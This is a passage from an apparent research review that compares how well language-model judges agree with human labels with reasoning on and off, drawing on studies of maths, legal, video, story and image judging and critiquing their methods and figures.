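Reasoning made almost no difference when the judge had a rubric but helped when it had none, presumably because the model then used its reasoning to work out what a good answer would contain. A judge of people's tastes usually has no rubric, so this result counts in favour of reasoning. However, many BIGGENBench tasks have plainly right or wrong answers, and a judge can guess the criteria for those more easily than the criteria for a good poem. Even in the worst case, supplying the rubric raised the correlation far more than reasoning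 did.

The models in these two studies date from 2024, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models with that training judge translations and summaries that people had also rated. DeepSeek-R1 mostly did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on. For English–German translations, the correlation with human scores was 0.364 for R1 and 0.490 for V3, and for summaries the averages were 0.351 and 0.399. Smaller models trained on R1's reasoning also generally did worse than models of the same size without that training.

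R1 was much better than V3 at judging whether a summary's claims matched the article (0.565 compared with 0.331) and much worse at judging fluency (0.157 compared with 0.356). OpenAI's models showed almost the reverse, with the reasoning model o3-mini worse than GPT-4o-mini at checking claims (about 0.24 compared with 0.43) and better at judging fluency and coherence. The results therefore don't support a general rule that reasoning helps judges check claims but makes them worse at judging how well a summary reads. Both comparisons are between models with different training, so the differences may have little to do with reasoning itself.

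It is unclear why reasoning helped so much more in the tests of Qwen3 models than in these studies. The labels differ, but so do the models, the prompts and the form of the judgment (some judges picked a winner and others gave a score). Training in reasoning can't fully explain the gap, because R1 was also trained extensively to reason. A cleaner experiment would run one judge on the same pairs of answers with reasoning on and off, and compare its verdicts with two sets of labels, one for which answer is correct and one for which answer people preferred.

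### When the judge already has the answer

How much reasoning helps a judge in maths depends partly on whether the judge has to solve the problem. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small models to mark solutions by two other language models as correct or incorrect, and gave the judges the right answer along with the question. Thirteen of the judges marked everything twice, once with a limit of 10 tokens for the verdict and once with room for 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

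On maths, quick verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for 8 of the 13 judges, typically by 2 to 7 points on the datasets where they helped. On general common-sense questions, reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out who or what a pronoun refers to. Laddha and colleagues suggest that marking maths is easy once the judge has the answer, because it only has to compare two numbers or expressions.

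The prompts differed too. The one for quick verdicts told the judge to look only at the final answer, and the labels were based only on that answer. A judge that reasoned through the whole solution might have rejected a correct answer because the working was flawed. That verdict would count as an error even though the flaw was real. The same thing could happen with preferences if a judge marks down a story for a real weakness that readers didn't care about.

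A judge that is good at marking answers right or wrong may not be good at rating quality. Phi-4, one of Microsoft's small models, was the most accurate at marking solutions, but its scores for conversations correlated at only 0.21 with those of much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason, reached 0.57, the highest of all the judges. This is some evidence that learning to reason can help with open-ended scoring, although a judge that agrees with larger models may not agree with people.

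*Rethinking LLM Judges* tested LLM judges on competition maths solutions that people had graded. Letting the judge reason without a set structure made no significant difference to its agreement with the human grades, and often made its scores less consistent. Structured reasoning often improved agreement, especially in models trained to reason. The most reliable method tested was a simpler one, in which the judge compared the student's solution directly with a reference answer in a single pass.

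### Does longer reasoning help more?

To test whether longer reasoning makes a judge more accurate, researchers need to run the judge on the same items at different effort settings. Comparing its long chains of thought with its short ones can't answer the question, because their length depends on the item being judged. Larionov and colleagues found that models wrote more about translations and summaries they rated as poor.

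*The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on legal decisions. It gave five models the facts of 100 Chinese criminal cases and asked whether the prosecutor had prosecuted, dropped the case for lack of evidence, dropped it because the suspect was not criminally liable, or dropped it as a matter of discretion even though the suspect was guilty. There were 25 cases with each outcome, and each model judged every case eight times at each setting. The table gives the overall score, which equals accuracy if a model answers every case.

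| Model | Least reasoning | Best setting | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 65.0% (high) | 41.3% (extra high) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.6% | 80.4% (medium) | 79.9% (high) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1% | 68.4% (1,024 tokens) | 66.1% (4,096 tokens) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.0% | 71.8% (extra high) | 71.8% (extra high) |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 64.1% | 74.0% (2,048 tokens) | 73.4% (4,096 tokens) |

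All five models scored higher with some reasoning than with the least available. With more reasoning than that, three of them changed by only a point or two, and DeepSeek's score was still rising slowly at its highest setting. But GPT-5.4's score fell by almost 24 points between its high and extra-high settings.

That fall looks more like missing answers than bad judgment. Lu and colleagues also scored the models on the simpler question of whether the prosecutor would charge the suspect, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 47.7%, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the model had answered every case but judged badly, this score should have held up better, because even a poor guess between two options is often right. But both scores fell by about 37% relative to where they started. We would expect this if many runs ended without a usable answer, for instance because the model reached its output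 limit while still reasoning. The scores are consistent with the model giving no valid answer for a third to just over half of its runs (depending on how the scoring treated blanks) and being about as accurate as before in the rest. This is an inference from the published scores, and counting the valid answers would test it directly.

Unfinished reasoning is still a drawback of high effort, because a judge that never reaches a verdict is useless. A developer can address this by allowing more text or running the judge again, but neither would help a judge whose reasoning leads it to the wrong verdict.

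The discretionary decisions are more relevant to preferences because they depend less on rules and more on a prosecutor's sense of what a case deserves. GPT-5.4's score for identifying them was 0.45 with no reasoning and 0.38 at medium effort, even though its score for cases without criminal liability rose from 0.54 to 0.78. Qwen3.6-Max's score on discretionary decisions rose from 0.55 to 0.69 with an allowance of 512 tokens, then fell to 0.61 at 4,096. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved throughout. The results are mixed and cover only 25 discretionary cases, so they are at most a hint that long reasoning is less useful for discretion than for rules. A prosecutor's official decision is also very different from a reader's enjoyment of a story.

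A test with videos also showed a gain from a little reasoning, followed by a plateau. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) uses pairs of answers to questions about video collections lasting around 100 hours. Islam and Song planted visual errors in the answers, such as a wrong colour or gesture, and the better answer in each pair has no errors or milder ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, judging from a selection of frames and audio, scored as follows.

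| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Average length of output |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51.7% | 364 tokens |
| Low | 59.2% | 1,035 tokens |
| Medium | 59.5% | 1,447 tokens |
| High | 59.7% | 1,948 tokens |

Increasing reasoning effort from minimal to low raised the judge's accuracy from roughly chance to slightly above it. Going from low to high nearly doubled the judge's output and raised accuracy by half a percentage point, or about three of the 630 pairs. More thinking may have helped little because the judge often lacked the evidence it needed. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges in their study got wrong, and found that in about 61% of them the search system had never retrieved the deciding moment of video.

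In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) found that the benefit of more reasoning effort varied between models. The judges read a maths problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and decided whether the proof should pass. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort from default to high increased its reasoning from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400 and quadrupled the cost. Its decisions matched the human graders' decisions on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both settings. Ten decisions changed, with equal numbers of corrections and new mistakes. On a different sample of 200 proofs, the agreement of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with human graders rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at extra-high effort.

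Grayzel concludes that reasoning effort matters for some models and not for others, but the two models' very different starting points could explain the result just as well. Gemini already reasoned at length by default. GPT-OSS-120B at minimal effort did barely better than a judge that rejects every proof, which would have scored about 69% because most proofs in the sample were bad. Both results fit the video test, where the gain came from going from almost no reasoning to a moderate amount.

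Larionov and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort did make o3-mini a better judge of some translations. The correlation between its scores and human scores for English–German translations was 0.471 at low effort, 0.517 at medium and 0.577 at high. The correlation also rose for Chinese–English, but hardly changed for Hebrew–English. For summaries, it stayed between 0.333 and 0.337 at every setting. The model judged translations by listing individual errors and rating how serious they were, so longer reasoning may have helped it find more errors. It had less to search for when rating how well a summary reads.

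The labels in the studies of legal cases, videos and proofs record official decisions, planted errors and grades, not taste. Only the ratings of summaries come close to recording what readers liked. These studies also predate the strongest models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that larger judges had less room to improve because they already judged well without long reasoning. Newer models may therefore gain less from reasoning on tests like RewardBench, but we can't infer from this whether they would gain or lose on matters of taste.

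### One longer attempt or several?

A developer with spare computing power can have the judge evaluate the same answer several times instead of once at greater length. How well this works depends on what causes the judge's errors.

In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, averaging five direct scores worked better than reasoning once when the judge had a rubric and a reference answer (0.664 compared with 0.635). An average can reflect uncertainty that a single score doesn't show. When the judge had neither, reasoning once worked better (0.466 compared with 0.422).

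Reasoning also improved accuracy more than repetition did in Jayarao and colleagues' tests. Combining direct verdicts from the 4-billion-parameter model took three times the computation of a single verdict and raised its average accuracy by about 0.9 points. Thinking raised it by 10.5 points and used less computation than combining verdicts. On the hard chat items, the combined verdicts gained only 1.6 points, which suggests that the model was making the same mistakes each time.

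Developers can also combine several verdicts from a judge that already reasons. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B three times on the same proofs at extra-high effort. A majority vote agreed with the human graders 84.7% of the time, no better than the average of 85.1% for a single run. Passing a proof only if all three runs passed it raised agreement to 88.8%. This judge tended to pass too many bad proofs, so the stricter rule corrected a bias as well as reducing noise. The rule wouldn't help a judge that was already too harsh, and it has no obvious equivalent for choosing between two stories, where being stricter with one means being more lenient with the other.

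Using several different models has brought mixed results. On 1,000 proofs, a majority vote of three inexpensive models agreed with the human graders 86.3% of the time, slightly less than the best single model (87.3%). When a proof passed only if all three models passed it, agreement was 87.9%, too close to the best single model to be a clear improvement. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, juries of three models added only 0.06 points to accuracy.

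Letting the judges discuss the case was worse still. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give independent verdicts, then read and criticise one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. This lowered accuracy in every version they tried, including one where all three judges were copies of the same model. *Rethinking LLM Judges* also found that debate consistently did worse than simpler methods at grading maths, possibly because judges that were initially right can be persuaded by a confident but mistaken argument. Independent votes avoid this problem because no judge sees another's reasons.

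## Does reasoning help AI judges choose the better story?

Results from two creative-writing benchmarks seem to conflict. On LitBench, a judge that wrote out its reasoning was less accurate than one that immediately named the better story. On WritingPreferenceBench, the most accurate model by far was a reasoning judge. LitBench is the better test of reasoning because its judges learned from the same stories, but it covers only one way of teaching a judge to reason. WritingPreferenceBench doesn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, and its evidence for reasoning comes from a single model.

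### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The judge sees two stories written for the same prompt and has to pick the one with more upvotes. For example, one prompt asks for two sentences that will make the reader cry. In the winning story, a man hopes to wake up and find that the woman he lost is still alive. The losing story is about the return of a first love.

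Older posts have had longer to collect upvotes, so raw counts would be a poor label. The researchers paired stories only if the winner was posted later and the gap in upvotes was at least a quarter of the winner's total. Winners were longer in 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until winners were shorter about as often as longer. This left 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards and 43,827 pairs of earlier stories for training.

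Fein and colleagues trained three kinds of judge on the earlier stories. A scalar reward model gave each story a numerical score, a direct judge answered "A" or "B", and a reasoning judge wrote a rationale before answering. The best scalar model reached 78% accuracy and the best direct judge nearly matched it, but the reasoning judge reached only 72%. The difference is about 150 test pairs, which is far too many to be due to chance.

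Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds noise when a model judges narrative quality, but the loss in accuracy may instead come from training this judge to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1. When prompted to judge the test pairs itself, GPT-4.1 agreed with the upvotes only 70.2% of the time. A judge that imitates its reasoning could easily end up about as accurate.

The researchers don't say whether they told GPT-4.1 which story had won before it wrote its rationales. If they did, it was justifying a result it had been given, whereas the trained judge has to work out the result. If they didn't, perhaps three in ten of its rationales favoured the wrong story.

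Imitation also changes what the training rewards. The direct judge only had to learn which letter to write, while the reasoning judge also had to learn to predict every word of the rationale. With a 200-token rationale, the letter would make up about half a percent of the text, so the judge could become much better at sounding like GPT-4.1 without becoming much better at picking stories.

The way the researchers collected verdicts may have further disadvantaged the reasoning judge. They took one verdict per pair and had each judge always choose the most probable next word. This does not hurt the direct judge, but the reasoning judge follows a single chain of thought, which may end in a different verdict from most of the other chains it could have written. A majority vote over several chains might have recovered some of the loss.

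The reasoning judges improved with size, reaching 74% at best, while direct judges with about a billion parameters did roughly as well as larger direct judges. The largest models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a bigger reasoning judge might have caught up with the direct judges, but the trend across a few small models is weak evidence for that.

The researchers also tested ten models that had no training on LitBench, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73.1%. They told all ten to explain themselves before giving a verdict, so these results can't show how the models would have done without reasoning. The closest comparison is between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 71.0%, and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 70.0%. Chance could easily produce that difference.

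Judges were right about 15% more often when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations had little to do with accuracy. Plot is one of the easiest things about a story to describe, so this is weak evidence against the idea that judges go wrong by dwelling on whatever is easy to put into words. But judges may discuss the plot most when one story's plot is clearly better, and those pairs may be easier to judge anyway.

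A score of 78% on LitBench also doesn't mean that a judge can recognise good writing elsewhere. The best LitBench reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four other writing benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%, and 67% on a fifth. Those benchmarks consist largely of edited drafts by language models. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the story the reward model scored highest for each prompt with the one it scored lowest. They chose the higher-scored story 56.4% of the time. The 2025 preprint of *LitBench* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task.

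Neither test was run on the reasoning judge. Reasoning might help more with unfamiliar kinds of writing, where a judge can't rely on what it has learned about the tastes of one forum's users.

### Writing scored by trained raters

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, all written by language models. The eight genres include fiction, poetry and scripts, but also functional documents such as product manuals. The researchers removed texts with factual errors or serious grammatical errors, and trained raters scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three raters favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

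The researchers also meant to match the two texts in each pair for length, but they can't have matched them closely. The lengths of the winning English texts have a standard deviation of 1,802, compared with 593 for the losing ones, and these figures would be similar if each winner were about as long as its rival. A judge might therefore gain or lose accuracy by paying attention to length.

The table shows the accuracy of the seven reward models tested. The three RM-R1 models reason before they choose, and the other four are scalar reward models.

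| Reward model | Reasons first? | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |

Ying and colleagues compare 81.8% for reasoning models with an average of 52.7% for scalar ones, and conclude that judging subjective preferences requires reasoning. But the 81.8% is the best reasoning model's score in its better language, while the 52.7% is the average of four scalar models over both languages. The three reasoning models averaged 67.0% in English. Without the best one, the other two averaged 59.7%, which is lower than the best scalar model's score.

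The scalar average is doubtful. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English scores, to one decimal place, in seven of the eight genres. Two such different models would almost never match this closely, so at least one of the rows is probably a copying error. AceMath is also designed to score solutions to maths problems, so it was unlikely to judge fiction well. The other two scalar models averaged 57.9% in English, close to the two weaker reasoning models. The paper is also inconsistent about the best reasoning score in Chinese, which is 64.5% in the text but 73.3% in the table.

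One reasoning model did much better than the other two, although Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, made all three and gave them the same procedure for open-ended requests. The judge lists criteria, weights them, justifies its choices, compares the answers and names a winner. Writing out reasons therefore can't by itself explain the 25-point gap in English between the two 7-billion-parameter models.

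The models learned to reason in different ways. The most accurate one began as an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. Stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, wrote about 8,700 explanations of why the preferred answer to a request was better, and the Qwen model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts. The other two began as models already trained on about 800,000 examples of DeepSeek's reasoning and went straight to reinforcement learning.

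Reasoning habits learned from explanations of preferences may suit creative writing better than more general ones. But the models also differed in other ways before this training, so the comparison can't confirm this. The gap is also surprisingly large, because the same two 7-billion-parameter models were less than five points apart on average across three general benchmarks (73.9% and 69.2%). Another laboratory should repeat the 81.8% result before anyone relies on it.

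Ying and colleagues also prompted 14 general-purpose models to act as judges. These averaged 53.9% over both languages, and the models that reasoned did not do systematically better. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that subjective judgment requires reasoning, unless reasoning helps only models that have had the right training in how to reason.

Their classification wrongly counts DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as standard models, although both reason before they answer. Moving those two to the reasoning group changes little. The seven reasoning models then average 55.3% in English, and the other seven average 55.7%. But the models differ in size, developer and training, and the prompt asked all of them to justify their choices. At least one of the supposedly standard models, ByteDance's Seed-1.6, can also turn reasoning on or off automatically. The nearly identical averages are therefore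 only weak evidence that reasoning makes no difference.

OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, did worse than guessing. It scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese, and the Chinese figure is too far below 50% to be chance. Unless many of its answers were missing or invalid, o3 tended to prefer the texts that the raters liked less, much as the reward models in JudgeBreak did on expert-labelled creative writing. If a model's preferences consistently differ from the raters', more reasoning won't necessarily bring them closer.

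Some genres contain too few pairs to show whether reasoning does worse on, say, poems than on manuals. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs. The scores of 18.2% and 81.8% that Ying and colleagues cite as signs of instability would then be two and nine correct answers. A judge that guessed on 11 pairs would score below 30% or above 70% nearly a quarter of the time.

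### Can both results be right?

Two of the prompted judges were tested on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with 71.0% of the labels on LitBench but only 49.3% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini agreed with 70.0% and 56.6%. Both models reasoned on both benchmarks, so whether a judge reasons can't explain these drops.

The prompts differed, but the texts and labels probably matter more. In LitBench, judges choose which of two stories by people won more votes, while in WritingPreferenceBench they choose which of two texts by language models scored higher on a rubric for creative writing. The second benchmark also leaves out texts with obvious errors, and reasoning has helped judges most with finding errors.

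Differences in training could explain why reasoning seemed harmful in one benchmark and helpful in the other. LitBench's direct judges were trained on tens of thousands of pairs with the same kind of label as the test. Once a judge has learned what a forum's readers like, reasoning has little to add and may make its choices worse. The RM-R1 models were trained on general preferences, maths and code, so they may have needed reasoning to work out what makes a piece of writing good. Similarly, Yamauchi and colleagues found that reasoning helped GPT-4o much more when they removed its rubric and reference answer. Neither writing benchmark tests this explanation, which would require training direct and reasoning judges on the same data, then testing them on familiar and unfamiliar writing.

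Imitating another model's reasons doesn't always lower accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 examples. Its average accuracy on three general benchmarks was 79.2% when it learned to write both the verdicts and the reasons, compared with 76.6% when it learned only the verdicts.

That model was about four times the size of LitBench's largest reasoning judges, and the models that wrote its examples were given the winning answer. The general benchmarks also include maths and code, where we would expect reasoning to help. Any of these differences could explain why imitation helped on those benchmarks but not on Reddit stories. On the ordinary chat portion of RewardBench, the full RM-R1 training barely changed accuracy, which was 95.8% for the original model and 95.3% afterwards.

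### Later judges trained on stories

Newer work supports the idea that LitBench's reasoning judge did worse because it learned only by imitation. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba trained AI judges to choose between two continuations of a story. Professional screenwriters had labelled over 4,000 pairs for training and another 500 for testing.

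Gemini 2.5 Pro saw each training pair in both orders and explained its choice each time. The researchers kept its explanations only when it picked the screenwriters' choice both times. This left about 1,400 pairs, or roughly a third, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. Even a strong model therefore produced few explanations worth imitating.

The judges first learned to imitate these explanations, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct verdicts. The table compares their accuracy on the 500 test pairs with that of scalar reward models of the same sizes.

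| Model size | Scalar reward model | Reasoning judge after imitation | Reasoning judge after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% on the same test. After training by imitation alone, the judges scored within about three points of the model they had imitated, just as LitBench's reasoning judge scored within two points of GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then raised all three by five or six points. Some of that gain may come from extra data, because this stage used the pairs left over from the first stage and others that several AI models had labelled.

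The results show that a reasoning judge can surpass its teacher when training rewards its verdicts. They don't show that reasoning itself helped, because Li and colleagues compared their judges with scalar reward models, not with a direct judge, which learns to pick the winner without reasoning first. Scalar reward models and direct judges did about equally well on LitBench, but that may not hold for every dataset. The scalar models in Li and colleagues' study barely beat guessing, so they are a weak baseline.

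*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a judge can write something before its verdict without losing accuracy on LitBench. Its judge first lists criteria that suit the prompt, such as a plot twist and atmosphere for a scary story, and then picks a winner. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on LitBench's training pairs and a collection of short Chinese greetings. Accuracy on LitBench was 72.8% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 80.7% for the largest (8 billion). The largest model did slightly better than LitBench's best scalar model, which scored 78%.

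Wei and colleagues describe these figures as agreement with other AI judges. However, the scores they list for existing models match those LitBench reports for agreement with upvotes, so their labels are probably upvotes too.

Their judge may have avoided LitBench's problem because it chooses criteria from the prompt alone, before considering which story is better. Its early remarks therefore can't commit it to a winner the way praise for one story could. But Qwen3 is also newer than the models Fein and colleagues trained, and a Qwen3 judge that learned to answer without criteria might have done just as well. Wei and colleagues compared their judge with the same models before training, which shows the benefit of the whole training process, not of the criteria alone.

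Other recent results seem to favour scalar reward models for writing and reasoning judges for maths. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers that often ran to thousands of tokens. On writing, where judges picked the best of four texts, the top scalar model scored 83.1% and the top general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 4, scored 79.4%. On maths, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%, while most scalar models scored around 70%.

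The writing labels came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, so the writing scores measure agreement with other AI models, which may be a poor guide to what people enjoy. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models. A panel of AI judges favoured the reasoning models' stories in 89.0% of comparisons on qualities such as engagement, while human readers gave them only 58.0% of their votes. The judges tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. The study varied whether the writing model reasoned, not whether the judge did, but it shows that AI judges can share a strong preference that readers don't.

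Future tests that compare judges with and without reasoning will also need to prevent the direct judge from reasoning in its answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers, and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the direct model from writing out its reasoning. They then forced models to answer directly by starting the answer for them and cutting it off after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from reasoning compared with when they asked it for a direct answer, but 16.0 points compared with when they forced one. LitBench's trained direct judge avoids this problem because it learned to reply with a single letter.

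## Does reasoning help AI judges rate images?

When researchers ran the same AI judge with and without reasoning, its agreement with people about images usually changed very little, and in one study a model did clearly worse with reasoning. Reasoning has helped more when the judge had to check what a picture shows.

Images are a useful test because much of what people respond to in them is hard to put into words. If explaining a preference distorts it, the distortion should be easier to find with images than with stories, which are made of words.

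### How much of a picture's appeal can words capture?

Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, tested how well neural networks that weren't trained to judge beauty could predict people's beauty ratings. They showed the networks 900 photographs, each with an average rating from 100 to 110 people, then fitted a simple formula to predict those averages from the numbers inside each network. The best network trained only on images accounted for 75% of the variation that any predictor could explain. One version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, accounted for about 85%.

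The researchers then had a language model caption each photograph and predicted the ratings from the captions alone. These predictions accounted for only 39% of the variation in the ratings. The best of nine combinations of captioning system and language model reached 60%. As correlations with the human ratings, these figures are roughly 0.91 for CLIP, 0.61 for the first captions and 0.76 for the best ones.

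The captions came from fairly weak systems and mostly listed what was in the picture. A caption that mentions a beach at sunset leaves out the quality of the light, which a longer description could include. The gap therefore reflects how much these captions missed, and better ones might close some of it. A later paper from some of the same researchers, announced in VisNA Lab's *New Paper out in PNAS* (2025), reports that purely visual networks also explain most of the variation in the feelings that images evoke.

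### Rating creativity with reasoning on and off

*How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) is the most direct test of reasoning. It used 992 images that DALL-E 3, an image generator, had made from words that participants chose in an earlier study. Three trained raters had scored each image's creativity from 1 to 5. The study also used 1,500 sketches in which people had turned an incomplete shape into a drawing, taken from a larger collection that about 50 trained raters had scored.

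Three models rated every picture twice with the same prompt, once with reasoning off and once with it on. The table shows how strongly their ratings correlated with the human ratings.

| Model | Pictures | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | AI-generated | 0.636 | 0.648 | +0.012 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | AI-generated | 0.572 | 0.570 | −0.002 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | AI-generated | 0.637 | 0.562 | −0.075 |
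| Kimi K2.5 | Sketches | 0.550 | 0.544 | −0.005 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | Sketches | 0.462 | 0.444 | −0.018 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Sketches | 0.535 | 0.470 | −0.065 |

With this many pictures, chance would rarely produce losses as large as Qwen's, but it could easily produce the other four differences. The results therefore show that reasoning made Qwen worse and had no clear effect on the other two models.

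Reasoning did change many individual ratings. The correlation between a model's ratings with and without reasoning ranged from 0.51 to 0.76. For Kimi and GLM, the changes that brought ratings closer to people's seem to have roughly cancelled out the changes that moved them further away.

Each model rated each picture only once in each condition, always choosing the most probable next word. Averaging the ratings from several chains of thought might have recovered some of Qwen's loss, but Orwig and Beaty didn't test this. They also didn't collect reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash, the model that agreed best with people when answering directly (0.68 on both sets).

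The sketches were a poor test of whether a judge recognises creativity, because people gave higher ratings to drawings with more in them. The share of the image taken up by edges correlated at 0.64 with the human ratings. This crude measure did better than five of the six models that Orwig and Beaty tested without reasoning, and better than all three they tested with reasoning. On the AI-generated images, it correlated at only 0.17, so those images are a better test of whether a judge recognises creativity.

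The models rated the sketches for creativity rather than beauty, with instructions to focus on the originality of the idea and not on artistic quality. Reasoning didn't help, even though it is easier to argue that an idea is common than to explain why a line is graceful.

### What the reasoning text predicted

The reasoning text predicted the model's rating well. Orwig and Beaty removed all the digits from each chain of thought and asked another model, GPT-5.4 Nano, to guess the rating without seeing the picture. Its guesses correlated at 0.82 with the original model's ratings, and 69.8% were exactly right. They correlated less well with the human ratings, at 0.53 for the AI-generated images and 0.40 for the sketches.

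Orwig and Beaty treat this as a test of whether the reasoning merely justifies a rating the model has already chosen. They expected such justifications to be unrelated to the ratings, but a good justification would reveal the rating as clearly as reasoning that produced it. Removing the digits also leaves in phrases such as "moderately creative", which the sketch prompt defined as a 3. The result shows that the text and the rating match, but not which one determined the other.

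Excluding 82 sketches that people couldn't agree on, the models identified the object correctly, or nearly so, in their reasoning about 65% of the time. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 when they named the right object and 0.43 when they named the wrong one. If the ratings had depended heavily on the written descriptions, we would expect wrong descriptions to lower the correlation more. The models may have based their ratings mostly on the drawing itself rather than on what they wrote about it.

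The researchers also had three other models classify the 562,053 sentences of reasoning. Models that wrote more about originality tended to rate a picture lower than people did, and those that wrote more about visual quality tended to rate it higher. We would expect this if reasoning gives extra weight to whichever quality the model writes about most. However, a model that already judges a picture unoriginal will also write more about clichés, so the pattern doesn't show that the writing changed the rating.

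### Judges trained to reason about images

None of these models were specially trained to judge images. Several research groups have trained judges to reason about images and reported high accuracy, but not all have checked whether the reasoning caused it.

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on about 80,000 pairs of images labelled with human preferences. The researchers showed a larger model each pair and the human choice, and had it write a justification for that choice. They kept the 72% of justifications from which the larger model could work out the choice without being told, and trained the smaller judge to write similar ones.

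On two benchmarks of images generated from text, RationalRewards scored 64.2% and 69.8%, while UnifiedReward, an open reward model that the researchers class as scalar, scored 59.8% and 67.9%. On edited images, RationalRewards beat another scalar model, EditReward, by 3 to 14 points. Some of this advantage may come from the newer model that RationalRewards was built on, since a version built on an older model scored 66.4% on the second text-to-image benchmark, slightly below UnifiedReward.

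Wang, Wei and colleagues don't report how the trained judge does with its reasoning switched off, or how a direct judge would do after training on the same pairs. Their closest comparison is with a judge trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning without learning from the human choices. It scored 57.4% on the first benchmark, down from 59.4% before training. Because both trained judges reason, the comparison shows the value of learning from human choices but gives little evidence about whether reasoning helps.

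Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PreferThinker*, test their judge with and without reasoning. The judge predicts one person's taste from examples of images that person likes and dislikes. When it reasons, it first writes a profile of the person's preferred art style, colour, medium, saturation and level of detail. It then scores two new images on each of these and picks the one with the higher total.

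The researchers ran the main test on simulated users, giving each one a random profile and using an image generator to make pictures that fitted it. Across four groups of these users, the judge averaged 94.5% accuracy with reasoning and 93.2% without. On choices by 894 real users of Pick-a-Pic, a site for generating images, it scored 65.7% with reasoning and 65.2% without, a difference of four or five choices.

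The simulated users should have been close to ideal for a reasoning judge, since their tastes consisted entirely of qualities the judge had learned to name, but reasoning added only about a point. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with real preferences that are "hard-to-articulate". The drop of almost 30 points from simulated to real users is consistent with this, although the Pick-a-Pic labels also record more general preferences, such as whether an image matches its prompt.

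### Skipping the reasoning after training

*RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller difference. Its judge scores attempts to sharpen a blurry, low-resolution picture. At least three people ranked each set of four attempts by how faithful the added detail was to the original and how plausible it looked. An attempt that turned a blurry tiger into a cat, for example, would rank low.

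The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write out the problems it saw in a picture before scoring it. They then made the model skip this step by filling in an empty reasoning section. On 200 sets of pictures, the model agreed with the human rankings on 85.0% of comparisons with reasoning and 84.9% without. On sets that included pictures from unfamiliar systems, the figures were 80.2% and 79.8%. People agreed with one another at about the same rate, 84.7% on the first group of sets and 81.8% on the second.

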